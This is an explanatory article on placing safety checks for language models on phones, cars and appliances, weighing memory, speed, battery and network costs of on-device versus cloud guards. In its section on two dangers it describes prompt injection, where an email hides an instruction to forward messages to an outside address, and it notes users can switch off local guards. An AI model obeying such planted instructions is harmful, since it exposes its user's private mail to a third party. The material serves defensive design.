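# Securing language models on phones, cars and home appliances: the limits of computing power and bandwidth

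## Where language models run and where they are checked

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When ChatGPT made such programs famous in 2022, they ran in data centres, and phones mainly passed messages to them. Smaller models now run on phones, in cars and in household devices, and many products combine a small model on the device with a large remote one. The companies that supply these models add checks meant to stop harmful answers and unwanted actions. Each check is also a program, often a second language model, and uses memory, computing time, energy and sometimes a network connection. A phone has much less of these to spare than a data centre.

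### One email, three routes

Suppose someone opens a long email and tells the phone's assistant to summarise it and reply.

If all the work happens on the phone, software first joins the instruction to the text of the email and splits the result into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes, each about four characters of English. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages that follow. In the prefill stage, the model processes all the tokens of the prompt and stores the intermediate results in memory. In the decoding stage, it produces the answer one token at a time, using each new token to compute the next, until it produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Nobody knows beforehand how long the answer will be, and the memory it needs varies from request to request.

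Running a language model mostly means multiplying by its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The weights have to fit in the phone's memory alongside everything else it is running, so developers shrink them, mainly by quantisation, which means storing each number with fewer bits. *Large Language Model Deployment on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices* (Maliakkal, Makin and colleagues, 2026) puts a model of 7 billion weights at about 13 gigabytes in 16-bit form and about 4 gigabytes in 4-bit form, with some loss of precision. The phone's neural processing unit (NPU), a part of its chip built for running neural networks, does the arithmetic faster and with less power than a general-purpose processor. Google's Gemini Nano runs locally on Android phones such as the Pixel 8 Pro. A model that runs locally can summarise an email without a network connection, and the email stays on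 the phone.

When the model runs in the cloud, the phone does almost no work. In the arrangement that *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes, the device sends the raw prompt and a conversation identifier to the data centre, whose servers carry out both stages and return text. Encryption can protect the email on its way there but does not hide it from the provider, whose servers need the readable text.

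"Split" can mean either of two designs. In the more common one, the phone keeps a small model and the data centre a large one, and software decides which of them gets each request. *端侧大模型安全风险与治理研究* (2025), a study of on-device model security by the Chinese research institute 赛迪研究院 (CCID), calls this the mainstream arrangement. It says the small model recognises what the user wants and handles simple, frequent tasks, while harder ones go to the cloud after software has encrypted the data and removed sensitive details. For example, the phone might summarise an email itself but use the cloud to draft a delicate reply.

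The other design splits a single model in two. *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* evaluates a system in which 4,096 numbers represent each token inside the model. The device processes 96 of them and the cloud processes the other 4,000. The network then carries the model's intermediate results instead of words, and these can be large enough to congest it.

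*Empowering Edge Agents* (2026) compares device-only, cloud-only and split operation for agents, which are language models that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps. Splitting the work between device and cloud gave a favourable balance of task success, resource use and exposure of private data, including when the researchers used a different cloud model. How well each way of splitting worked depended on how capable the device's model was.

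A product's label does not reliably show where a request is processed. CCID observes that many assistants sold as on-device still upload material to a data centre, for instance to interpret an instruction or analyse a screenshot, and that users often cannot find out what happens to it.

### Cloud, edge and end

Chinese engineers and officials often call the whole chain of machines "cloud-edge-end", where "end" means the user's device. Zhu (2024), in *Challenges and Responses in the Practice of Large Language Models*, defines the "cloud-edge-end collaborative architecture" as a distributed system that pools the computing, storage and communication resources of all three.

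*AI Flow* (An, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from a team at China Telecom, describes three tiers. End devices have limited processing and storage, so they suit light tasks and immediate interaction. Edge servers, for example at mobile base stations, have modest computing power, but data reaches them quickly because they are close to the user. Cloud clusters take the heaviest work, including training models. A home hub that serves several appliances can also act as an edge server. For the email, an edge server would offer a larger model than the phone can hold and would be closer than a distant data centre, though Chen and colleagues note that a single edge server has limited memory and power, which it has to share among many users.

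Machine-learning work was already being split between devices and the cloud on a large scale before the approach was applied to language models. *Collaborative Inference and Learning between Edge SLMs and Cloud LLMs* (2025) traces the idea to a 2021 survey by Alibaba's research academy and Zhejiang University. It also describes Walle, a system that spreads more than 300 machine-learning tasks, including product recommendations and 3D graphics, across devices and the cloud and handles over 10 billion calls a day.

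It has since become government policy in China. The *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), from the industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other state bodies, call for a "cloud-edge-devices" system of models, and separately for advances in on-device models and for AI-enabled phones, computers, tablets and smart home devices. Shanghai wants AI computers to support a "device-edge-cloud" computing network. Its plan, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市智能终端产业高质量发展行动方案（2026-2027年）* (2025), aims for at least ten million units each of AI computers, AI phones and newer kinds of AI device by 2027.

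Outside this three-part scheme, the meaning of "edge" varies. Chen and colleagues mostly mean servers at base stations or on a company's premises, while Maliakkal and colleagues mean phones or hobbyists' single-board computers. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in guidance that took effect in July 2026, uses "edge AI" for any AI that draws its conclusions "on or near the device", from smartphones to autonomous vehicles. In *Generative AI at the Edge*, Janapa Reddi calls phones and smart glasses edge devices and puts servers in the 5G network in a separate class. Zhu distinguishes three tiers but still describes the edge as "the device side connected to the cloud service".

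A guard that "runs at the edge" may run on a phone, where it uses the battery and the owner can tamper with it, or on a server in a telecom operator's locked cabinet. The difference matters a great deal for safety, so the terms "device", "edge server" and "cloud" are clearer.

### Four places for a check

A model that has only learned to continue text will continue harmful text as readily as any other text. Janapa Reddi recounts how developers responded by training models further on instructions and on human judgements of their answers. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Refusal training is part of this later stage and teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Because it changes the weights themselves, the refusals are copied along with the model and need no extra memory, which is useful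 on a phone. It also means that any later change to the weights may change the refusals.

A guardrail is any check outside a model's own training that screens the model's inputs, outputs or actions. It can be as simple as a list of forbidden words. A guard model is a more capable guardrail. It is a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as allowed or not allowed, and it needs its own memory and computing time.

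A guard can check the instruction and the email before the main model starts. If it blocks the request, the main model doesn't have to run. But because the guard checks the request before there is a reply, it may allow an innocent-looking question that leads to a dangerous answer, or block an alarming one that would have led to a harmless answer.

Refusal training takes effect inside the model as it writes the answer. Developers can also attach a small classifier to the model's intermediate results. This takes far less computing power than running a second language model but requires access to the model's internals.

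A guard that runs after the model can check the actual summary and draft reply. But the model generates its answer one token at a time, so the provider must either hold the answer back until the guard has checked all of it, which makes the user wait, or show it as it is generated and accept that part of a bad answer may appear before the guard stops it.

The remaining place to check is just before the assistant acts, such as when it is about to send an email. This check can work without interpreting language. A few lines of ordinary code can compare the recipient with the person who wrote the original email, or the phone can display the draft and wait for the user to approve it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to define which actions need human approval beforehand, and to build overrides and shutdown controls that do not rely on the AI's cooperation.

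Checking actions before they happen is difficult on phones because of how some assistants operate apps. CCID describes assistants that take a screenshot, work out what is on it and then simulate taps in other companies' apps. They use an accessibility permission, designed for people with disabilities, that lets software read everything on the screen and operate it. Some manufacturers turn the permission on automatically for a command and off again afterwards, so the user hardly notices it was active. A check before the action has to catch the simulated tap, but the app that receives the tap may have no sign that a program made it.

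### Two dangers

Guardrails address two dangers. The first is a user who asks for something harmful, such as instructions for a weapon or a threatening letter to a former partner. The second is prompt injection, in which a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them. For example, an email might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten messages to an outside address. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security lists prompt injection among the threats that generative models bring to edge devices, and warns that the models' output can trigger harmful actions.

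A guard model that reliably catches the weapon request can miss the hidden line in the email, because a sentence about forwarding ten messages contains no harmful language. The same words would be a proper command if the user had typed them, and they are an attack only because they came from the email. A defence therefore has to track which words came from the user and which from the email, and compare what the assistant is about to do with what the user wanted. The check before an action is useful mainly because it can make this comparison. It does little against a user who asks for a weapon, because the answer itself is the harm and that user would confirm any action needed to get it.

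Someone who wants weapon instructions has a reason to disable the guard and, if it runs on their phone, has physical access to the hardware. A mailbox owner wants the check for injected instructions to work and will leave it on. A guard that the owner can switch off may therefore be adequate against injected instructions but nearly worthless against a determined user.

### A phone, a car and a refrigerator

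Apple splits the iPhone's AI work between the device and servers. In a joint statement published in January (Google, 2026), Apple and Google said that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, would continue to run on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, the server system Apple uses for heavier requests. Apple's research paper, quoted in iDrop News' *Siri Isn't Gemini*, describes five resulting models, some for the device and some for servers. iGeeksBlog's *Apple confirms its new AFM 3 models were built with Google* reports that the model meant for complex reasoning and for work with other software runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's cloud, under the same privacy guarantees as the rest. An iPhone may therefore produce a summary on the device but send the same user's more demanding request to a Google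 data centre.

CCID names NOMI GPT, from the Chinese carmaker NIO, as a typical on-device model for cars, which would mean it runs on the car's own computer. Given what the institute found about phone assistants, a system described as "on-device" may still send data out.

Samsung's refrigerator has a screen and a camera that recognises the food inside, but at least part of the language model's work happens on Google's machines. Samsung (2025) announced that an improved version of the food recognition would use Google Gemini and Google Cloud. The refrigerator came out in March 2026; the previous model could recognise only 37 fresh foods and 50 packaged ones, according to Asia Business Daily's *"AI Now Manages Ingredients"*. The accompanying food manager requires Wi-Fi and a Samsung account, according to the conditions of use in Samsung's *Sustainability in Our Products*.

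Several companies therefore help produce a single answer, and any of them could run the check. CCID proposes that device makers secure the hardware, vet apps and supervise the use of sensitive permissions. Model providers would be responsible for the model's reliability and resistance to attack, app developers would collect no more data than they need, and cloud companies would protect whatever reaches them. CCID does not assign anyone to screen prompts and answers.

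When a phone loses its signal, it cannot reach a guard that runs in the cloud. The system can then fail open, which lets requests through unchecked, or fail closed, which blocks even harmless ones, and it is not obvious which is right. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security asks that local protections keep working when cloud-based security services are out of reach, but this helps only if the device can run a useful protection. Every product of this kind therefore raises the questions of who runs the check, on whose hardware, and what happens when it cannot run.

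## What devices and networks can carry

To work without a connection, a guard has to fit in the device's memory alongside everything else and finish before the user loses patience. Much of this can be calculated in advance with a few formulas, which people accept even when they disagree about where checks should run. The same formulas give the size of the data centre needed to check the conversations of a billion devices instead.

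### Memory

The weights of a model take up this much memory:

bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Three billion weights at 4 bits need 1.5 gigabytes (GB). At 16 bits they need 6 GB.

The formula uses the number of weights held in memory, which a model's advertised size can understate. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, measured six small models on a graphics card rented through Google's Colab service. Google's Gemma 4 E2B has 2.3 billion "effective" weights, which would take 4.6 GB at 16 bits each, but it occupied 9.52 GB. The effective count leaves out some stored weights, not all of which are used for every token.

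Models stored at 4 bits tend to be larger than 4 bits per weight would imply. The 1.5-billion-weight version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 should take up 0.75 GB, but Huang and colleagues measured 1.08 GB, probably because common software leaves the model's vocabulary table at 16 bits. That table has 151,936 entries of 1,536 numbers each, which take up 0.47 GB. The remaining weights take up 0.63 GB at 4 bits, for a total of 1.10 GB, close to the measured size.

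A running model also needs room for the intermediate results of the text it has already processed. For every token, each layer of the model stores a "key", which later tokens use to judge whether this one is relevant to them, and a "value", which they draw on if it is. Engineers call this store the key-value cache. Its size is

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

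where a head is one of several units in a layer that compare tokens in parallel. In older models every head has its own keys and values, while in many newer ones several heads share a set. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, list the dimensions of the same Qwen model: 28 layers and 12 heads of 128 numbers, with two shared sets of keys and values. At 2 bytes per number, each token adds about 29 kilobytes (KB). A conversation of 2,048 tokens needs 59 megabytes (MB), and the longest text the model accepts, 32,768 tokens, needs 0.94 GB. Huang and colleagues use a version of the formula that counts all 12 heads, which for this model gives six times too much.

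On a phone with 8 GB of memory, a main model of 3 billion weights at 4 bits takes 1.5 GB. Adding a guard with 1 billion weights at the same precision brings the total to 2 GB, and adding one with 8 billion brings it to 5.5 GB. Free memory depends on the phone and on what its owner has open, but if the operating system and apps take 4 GB, 4 GB is left for the models. The small guard fits, because the two models stay under 3 GB even with a few hundred megabytes for past context and the 15 to 25 percent that Huang and colleagues allow for running the software. The large guard is 1.5 GB over the limit before those additions, but it would fit on a phone with 12 GB.

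Maliakkal and colleagues call a 7-billion-weight model at 4 bits feasible for phones with 4 GB of memory. The weights alone would fill that memory, so running the model is feasible only in theory, leaving no room for a guard.

A phone could instead keep the guard in storage and load it into memory when needed. Storage is more plentiful than memory. Android Authority's *The average smartphone will get more storage in 2026, despite price hikes* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that local AI takes 40 to 60 GB of storage. But loading is slow. Tummalapalli and colleagues ran the 1.5-billion-weight model on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, fitted with an AI accelerator. The first word took 11.9 seconds to appear when the model had to load first, and 1.3 seconds when it was already in memory. A guard that has to check every message therefore needs to stay in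 memory.

### Writing is slow, reading is faster

To write one token, the chip has to fetch practically all of the model's weights from memory. It can multiply them much faster than the memory delivers them, so the memory's bandwidth, the amount of data it can supply per second, sets the pace:

time per token ≈ size of the weights ÷ memory bandwidth

A phone that reads 1.5 GB of weights for each token at 60 GB per second takes 25 milliseconds per token, so it can write at most 40 tokens a second. Longer contexts slow it further, because the chip also has to read the stored context for each token. When the Qwen model's context is full, the stored context is larger than the model's 0.75 GB of 4-bit weights, and each token takes more than twice as long as with an empty context.

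Reading a prompt works differently. The chip fetches a batch of weights once and applies it to many tokens together, so arithmetic becomes the limit, as Chen and colleagues also explain. Each token costs about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition:

reading time ≈ 2 × number of weights × tokens ÷ operations per second

A guard model reads a prompt and answer of perhaps 2,000 tokens and outputs a verdict of only a few tokens, so its speed depends mainly on the second formula, the one for reading. On an iPhone 16 Pro, Tummalapalli and colleagues measured an average reading speed of 607 tokens a second for the 1.5-billion-weight model. If reading time grows in proportion to model size, a guard with 1 billion weights would need about 2.2 seconds to read 2,000 tokens on that phone, and one with 8 billion would need nearly 18 seconds.

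The wait can be shorter than these totals, since a guard can read the answer while the main model is still writing it. In the iPhone test, the model took about 32 seconds to write an answer of 819 tokens. A guard of the same size would need 1.8 seconds to read that answer and the 258-token prompt, adding about 5 percent to the chip's work. Memory limits a small guard on a phone more than time does.

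### The "three walls"

Huang and colleagues describe the limits as three "walls", for memory, length of text and computation. They argue that a developer whose language model hits any of them has to compress it, split it or approximate its calculations, and that each remedy weakens the model's defences. Their formulas are meant to show when a developer has no choice but to make these changes. The memory formula is correct except for its count of attention heads, but the other two do not describe how current devices and software behave.

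For computation, they estimate the time per token as

(2 × weights × 2 + tokens × layers × heads × numbers per head) ÷ operations per second

The formula counts the two operations per weight twice, although Huang and colleagues count them once elsewhere in the paper. A larger error is that it counts only arithmetic operations and omits memory bandwidth, which they themselves say limits the writing of tokens.

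The Raspberry Pi's accelerator, a Hailo-10H, is rated at 40 trillion operations a second. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the formula predicts 0.15 milliseconds per token, or more than 6,000 tokens a second. Tummalapalli and colleagues measured 6.9 tokens a second, close to the manufacturer's figure of 6.82, and attribute the low speed mainly to the accelerator's memory bandwidth.

Huang and colleagues suggest 100 milliseconds per token as the limit for real-time use. By their formula, a phone chip performing 35 trillion operations a second could run a model of nearly 900 billion weights within that limit, so no model that fits into a phone would exceed it. The bandwidth formula is more useful. At 60 GB per second, a phone can read 6 GB in 100 milliseconds, which is 12 billion weights at 4 bits but only 3 billion at 16. That explains why developers quantise for speed, which the formula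 by Huang and colleagues cannot explain because it does not include the number of bits per weight.

Even so, the gain in speed depends on software. Huang and colleagues found that 4-bit storage made five of the six models slower and only Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini faster. Qwen's time per token rose from 43 to 96 milliseconds. Huang and colleagues describe three of the slowdowns as improvements, but their table lists longer times. Software that stores numbers at 4 bits often has to expand them before multiplying them, and on some hardware the expansion takes more time than the smaller size saves. The measured times come from a graphics card, and the paper's energy figures are the same times multiplied by an assumed 50 watts, so neither is much use to a phone maker.

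The limit on text length depends on the memory needed for a table of attention scores. To relate tokens to one another, each attention head scores every token against every other token, so the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length. Huang and colleagues assume that the device has to hold the whole table in memory. For the Qwen model at its full 32,768 tokens, the table would take 26 GB at 16 bits per score.

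Current software does not need to store the full table of attention scores. Attention routines such as FlashAttention work through the table in small tiles, keeping running totals and discarding the scores. A simpler method is to feed in the prompt piece by piece, as Tummalapalli and colleagues did on a Samsung phone with pieces of 128 tokens. Pieces of that size would cut the largest table for this model from 26 GB to about 0.1 GB. With 3 GB free after loading the weights, the limit under the formula by Huang and colleagues would be about 10,600 tokens. If only the context store had to fit in that memory, the limit would be more than 100,000 tokens, far beyond what the model accepts.

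The computation needed for scoring still grows with the square of the text's length, so long documents remain slow to check. Developers have to accept the longer wait, but they do not have to shorten the text or use the kind of less demanding approximation that Huang and colleagues worry about to fit the phone's memory.

### Phones and small boards under load

The formulas give upper limits on speed, and real devices fall well short of them. The table shows speeds for models stored at 4 bits.

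| Device | Weights | Tokens written per second | Energy per token | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 1.5 billion | 40.5 at best, 23.7 when hot | no data | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra | 1.5 billion | 12.2 at best, 10.4 sustained | about 0.15 joules, screen off | Tummalapalli and colleagues |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | 1.5 billion | 6.3 | 0.88 joules | Renney and colleagues |
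| NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano | 1.5 billion | 9.1 | 1.2 joules | Renney and colleagues |
| NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano | 3 billion | 6.3 | 1.7 joules | Renney and colleagues |

The figures for the boards come from *Cloud to Edge*, in which Renney, Trad and colleagues (2026) tested small computers of the kind manufacturers can build into machines. The Jetson board's memory bandwidth of 102 GB per second would allow about 68 tokens a second with a 3-billion-weight model, but the board reached only 6.3. Part of the gap arises because Renney and colleagues divide the number of tokens by the total elapsed time, including the wait for the first token. Without that wait, the speed would be about 8 tokens a second, still far below the limit. The bandwidth formula can therefore rule out a design, but a design that passes still needs testing on the actual device.

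Heat also limits phones, which have no fan. Tummalapalli and colleagues had language models on an iPhone and a Samsung phone write the same long essay 20 times, with one-second pauses between runs. The iPhone averaged about 37 tokens a second in the first two runs, slowed to about 25 soon after the third, and settled at 23.7 from the seventeenth, 41.5 percent below its peak. The Samsung phone started slower but lost only about 15 percent of its speed, with its screen off and settings chosen to keep it cool. The researchers tested one phone of each type, so the exact numbers may differ between units.

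When a phone heats up, the guard slows down along with the main model. The iPhone's reading speed ranged from 506 to 1,028 tokens a second, so the same check can take twice as long on a hot phone as on a cool one. Developers who set a fixed time limit for the guard have to plan for the slower speed or decide what happens when the time runs out.

Software caused a worse delay on the Samsung phone, which took 91 seconds to read the 258-token prompt, longer than the 60 seconds it took to write the essay. Tummalapalli and colleagues blame the way the software handles 128-token pieces and say the figure does not reflect what the chip can do. The method that saves memory and keeps the phone cool can make reading very slow if the software handles it badly. Such a setting would be useless for a guard, which does nearly all of its work by reading, and a test of writing speed alone would miss the problem.

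Battery use was moderate. Twenty essays took 5 percent of the iPhone's charge and 7 percent of the Samsung's. At that rate, 50 long answers a day would use about an eighth of the iPhone's battery, and most answers people request are shorter than an 819-token essay. Maliakkal and colleagues cite a drain of 2 to 5 percent per minute of continuous use, compared with less than half a percent per minute in the iPhone test. The difference probably reflects larger models and older phones, so any claim about battery life needs to specify the phone and the model.

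Energy figures for the boards also conflict. Renney and colleagues and Tummalapalli and colleagues both ran a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on a Raspberry Pi with the same accelerator and got similar speeds, but the first group reported 0.88 joules per token and the second 0.27. The lower figure is based on an average power of 1.87 watts, which is less than the 3.5 watts the second group lists for the same board when idle. The higher figure, from a meter on the board's power input, is more believable.

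A household appliance that plugs into the wall doesn't depend on a battery, but its maker has to keep the price down. The smallest board that Renney and colleagues tested, the M5Stack LLM module, costs about 100 dollars and draws about 1.4 watts. It generated 2.6 tokens a second with a 1.5-billion-weight model and took about two seconds to begin answering a one-sentence question. That may be fast enough for a guard that checks short spoken commands, but it would be very slow for one that reads whole web pages.

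### The memory shortage

For years phone makers could expect memory to become cheaper, so a guard that did not fit on one year's phone might fit on the next year's. The average new phone had 8.4 GB of working memory in December 2025, a gigabyte more than a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in MacTech's *Apple’s average smartphone DRAM reached almost 10GB in December 2025* (2026). But memory prices rose steeply in 2026. TrendForce estimated in February that memory made up 30 to 40 percent of the cost of a phone's components, up from 10 to 15 percent historically (Evertiq, *Memory price surge threatens global smartphone production in 2026*, 2026). By the summer, memory cost more than the phone's main chip, according to Counterpoint's analysis in *Memory costs overtake smartphone chip costs* (Wang, 2026).

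The cause is the construction of AI data centres. The market research firm IDC said on 2 December 2026 that long-term contracts and AI orders tie up about half of memory makers' available capacity. According to Mediasat's *IDC* (2026), the firm expects the average phone price to rise 28.7 percent in 2026 and 16.5 percent in 2027, to 682 dollars, and shipments to fall to 953 million, the first annual total below a billion since 2012. IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028, and even then it expects new factories to supply AI and servers first because those buyers pay more.

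Counterpoint predicts that phone sales will fall by 6 percent in 2027, compared with IDC's forecast of 12.6 percent, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026). Like IDC, Counterpoint finds that manufacturers are reducing the memory in their phones as well as raising prices. TrendForce had earlier forecast that mid-range phones would have 8 GB of memory instead of 12 GB and that the cheapest would return to 4 GB, according to PhoneArena's *2026 horror*.

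These changes affect expensive and cheap phones differently. High-end phones increasingly come with 12 GB of memory as standard, which could conceivably fit even a large guard model. A 4 GB phone cannot comfortably fit a main model, let alone a second model to check it. IDC expects shipments of phones under 200 dollars to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, which would cut their share of new phones from about 42 to 19 percent. This will raise the average memory of new phones, but it will not help people who cannot afford the more expensive ones. Evertiq reports that people are keeping their phones longer, so a guard meant for everyone has to run on old phones for years.

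Moving the check to the cloud does not avoid the memory shortage, because cloud servers need memory too, and their owners are outbidding phone makers for it.

### Checking a billion devices in the cloud

To illustrate how large a cloud service that checked everyone's conversations would have to be, suppose that a billion devices each have 50 exchanges a day. Suppose also that each exchange has 2,000 tokens, including both prompt and answer. At four characters per token, that is 8 KB of text per exchange.

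The service would receive 400 terabytes a day, an average of 37 gigabits per second, and would have to process 100 trillion tokens a day. A guard with 8 billion weights performs about 16 billion operations per token, which makes 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day. If each accelerator, the type of processor that runs AI models in data centres, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the service would need about 46,000 of them. A guard with 1 billion weights would need about 5,800.

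These figures are averages over the whole day. If traffic in the busiest hour were twice the average, the larger guard would need about 93,000 accelerators. Renney and colleagues put the power of a data-centre processor at 300 to 380 watts or more, so even the 46,000 needed for average traffic would draw at least 14 megawatts before cooling. Hardware and power needs grow in proportion to the amount of text. An agent that reads long documents and web pages could easily process ten times as many tokens per exchange, and the service would need ten times the hardware.

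If the same work were spread across the phones, a guard with 1 billion weights would keep an iPhone 16 Pro busy for just under two minutes a day at the reading speed that Tummalapalli and colleagues measured. The 8-billion-weight guard would take about 15 minutes a day, if it fitted on the phone.

By comparison, the text adds very little to network traffic. Ericsson (2026), the network equipment maker, puts worldwide mobile data traffic at 229 exabytes a month in the third quarter of 2026, or about 7.6 million terabytes a day. Pictures add much more than text. The next table compares sending the text with sending one 500 KB picture per exchange. It assumes uploads make up a tenth of mobile traffic, the typical share Ericsson gives.

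| Checking a billion devices | Text, 8 KB per exchange | Picture, 500 KB per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data per day | 400 terabytes | 25 petabytes (25,000 terabytes) |
| Average rate | 37 gigabits per second | 2.3 terabits per second |
| Share of all mobile traffic | 0.005 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Share of mobile uploads | 0.05 percent | 3 percent |
| Data per device each month | 12 MB | 750 MB |

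Computing would rise much less than the data sent, because a guard that can interpret pictures first converts each one into tokens or something similar. If a picture becomes 1,000 tokens, computing rises by half, while the data sent rises more than sixtyfold. Checking text therefore strains data centres far more than networks, while checking pictures starts to strain both.

Compressed speech at 24 kilobits per second takes about 200 times as much data as a transcript of the same words. A phone can avoid sending the audio by transcribing it, but a guard that receives only the transcript cannot detect a threatening tone or a cloned voice. If a billion devices each sent ten minutes of video a day at 1.5 megabits per second, they would send about 113 petabytes a day, roughly 15 percent of today's mobile uploads.

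All of this traffic is new only if the main model runs on the device. If the main model runs in the cloud, the conversation is already there, and checking it takes computing power but no further upload. The calculation also leaves out the traffic needed to send guard models and their updates to devices.

### Upload speed and delay

Actual AI traffic is still small. On the network of an operator Ericsson does not name, consumer AI apps rose from 0.06 to 0.31 percent of mobile traffic in 18 months. Ericsson warns against assuming the same growth elsewhere. InfoCom's *Σε 18 μήνες πενταπλασιάστηκε το μερίδιο της GenAI σε δίκτυο κινητής* (2026) also reports Ericsson's estimate that ten exchanges a day with text, voice and uploaded images produce 60 to 90 MB a month. That is 200 to 300 KB per exchange, between the text and picture cases in the table. At that size, 50 exchanges a day would produce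 at most 450 MB a month, compared with the 25 GB the average smartphone uses.

The direction of this traffic is more of a problem than its volume. Operators built mobile networks to send video to phones, and about 10 percent of ordinary traffic is upload, from the phone to the network. For the AI apps on the operator's network, the share was about 30 percent. When a phone sends something to the cloud to be checked, almost all the traffic is upload, because the verdict sent back is tiny.

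Ericsson's *The rise of uplink demand in AI-driven mobile networks* (2026) calls upload capacity the new bottleneck. Uploads grew faster than downloads at 43 of 55 operators in 2025. By 2031, new AI uses bring upload traffic in cities to three times its 2025 level in the report's middle scenario and five times in its highest. These scenarios deserve some caution because Ericsson sells the equipment that would relieve such a bottleneck. The growth measured at the operators is firmer evidence that upload demand is rising.

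A single user cares about how long a check takes. Ericsson assumes that AI apps need an average upload speed of 1.5 megabits per second. At that speed, the 8 KB of text takes 43 milliseconds to send and the 500 KB picture takes 2.7 seconds. An accelerator of the kind assumed above could read 2,000 tokens with the 8-billion-weight guard in 80 milliseconds, if the request did not have to queue. If the signal's round trip adds another 100 milliseconds, checking the text takes less than a quarter of a second in total. The iPhone would need more than two seconds to check the same text with a guard an eighth of the size.

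On a good connection, the cloud can check a long text faster than the phone can. On-device checks, whose supporters often cite speed as an advantage, are faster only for short texts, for answers the guard can read as they appear, for large files and for poor connections. Poor connections are common enough to matter. Operators plan their networks so that 95 percent of users get adequate service, and Ericsson reports that people at the edge of a mast's coverage already have very low upload speeds. If such a user had an upload speed of 0.1 megabits per second, the text would take 0.6 seconds to upload and the picture 40 seconds.

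## The case for checking on the device

Supporters of on-device checking first cite privacy. A cloud guard needs readable text, so people have to trust whoever runs the server. A guard on the phone can read the same text and discard it without anyone else receiving a copy. When Apple opened its on-device language model to other companies' apps in June 2025, it advertised that the model worked offline, protected privacy and cost developers nothing to run.

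Google's phone app can listen to calls for signs of fraud. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the phone does all the processing and neither stores nor sends any audio or transcript. The other person on the line never agreed to the check, so the app beeps at the start of the call and every few minutes during it. A beep may be enough notice if the words stay on the phone, but far fewer callers would accept it if a company were receiving the conversation.

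A local guard also keeps working without a signal, so its maker mostly avoids having to choose between letting unchecked text through and blocking it. It avoids network delay too, which matters most for short texts. At the reading speed that Tummalapalli and colleagues measured on an iPhone, a model of 1.5 billion weights would read a 50-token chat message in less than a tenth of a second, about as long as a round trip to a data centre might take.

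The remaining argument is cost. Qualcomm, which makes the chips in many Android phones, argued in its 2023 white paper *The Future of AI Is Hybrid* that running generative AI only in data centres would become too expensive as use grew. Qualcomm profits if the work moves to phones, and the paper is about AI models in general, but the reasoning applies to guards too. Phone buyers have already paid for the processors in their phones, whereas a cloud service checking a billion devices would need thousands of accelerators.

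Checking on the device drains the battery and slows the device, so developers have to limit it. Google's Chrome browser uses a small local model to examine web pages that might be scams. Chrome's security team told The Hacker News (2025) that the browser triggers the model sparingly, limits the number of tokens, runs the check in the background and caps its use of the graphics processor. The local model only extracts warning signs, and Google's online Safe Browsing service decides whether the page is a scam.

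The user also needs a phone that can run the check. Lacsina (2025) notes in *Google ramps up AI scam protection in India* that more than 95 percent of smartphones in India run Android, but few are premium models. Google launched its AI call screening there only on its own Pixel phones. Phone makers are now cutting memory, so a check that depends on the buyer's hardware could leave many people without protection for years.

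### How Apple screens text

Apple's Foundation Models framework lets an app use the language model built into an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The model has about 3 billion weights, and the framework includes filters that Apple trained. Apple's *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), a talk for developers, explains this setup using a diary app as an example.

Apple's filters block any input that contains harmful content, including instructions, prompts and tool calls. The developer writes the instructions, which might tell the model to help people write by asking about their day. The user types the prompts, such as a complaint about a rough day. The model may also make tool calls, which are requests to other functions of the app, for example to look up an appointment.

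If the input passes, the model writes an answer and the filters screen that too. This addresses the main weakness of a guard that screens only the question, because the filters can still catch the harmful answer to a prompt worded to get past the input check.

When either check fails, the app receives an error and its developer decides what the user sees. Apple suggests ignoring the error if the app was offering something the user had not asked for. If the user is waiting for an answer, the app should explain that it cannot process the request, or offer an alternative. Apple's Image Playground, which generates pictures, lets people undo the prompt that caused the error.

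Apple does not tell developers whether the filters are separate language models or simpler classifiers, how large they are, or how harmful text must be before they block it. It also gives no figures for how often they miss harmful text or block harmless text. To measure these error rates, a developer has to build a set of test prompts and run them through the finished app, which Apple recommends anyway.

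Apple leaves much more to developers. It compares safety measures to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where a problem gets through only if the holes in every slice line up. Apple supplies only the bottom slice. Developers add safety instructions, decide how much users can type freely, and handle the risks specific to their app. A recipe app might need an allergy warning. A quiz app might need a list of forbidden words, or a classifier that its developer trains to block unsuitable subjects.

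Developers are also largely responsible for preventing prompt injection, since a filter for harmful content can easily miss it. Apple trained the model to obey instructions over prompts and warns developers never to put untrusted text in the instructions. But in an email assistant, the user's request and the email's text would both normally go into the prompt, so this training does not give the request priority over the email. The developer can add an instruction to treat the email only as material to summarise, but Apple concedes that carefully written instructions are not bulletproof.

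### When the filter blocks harmless text

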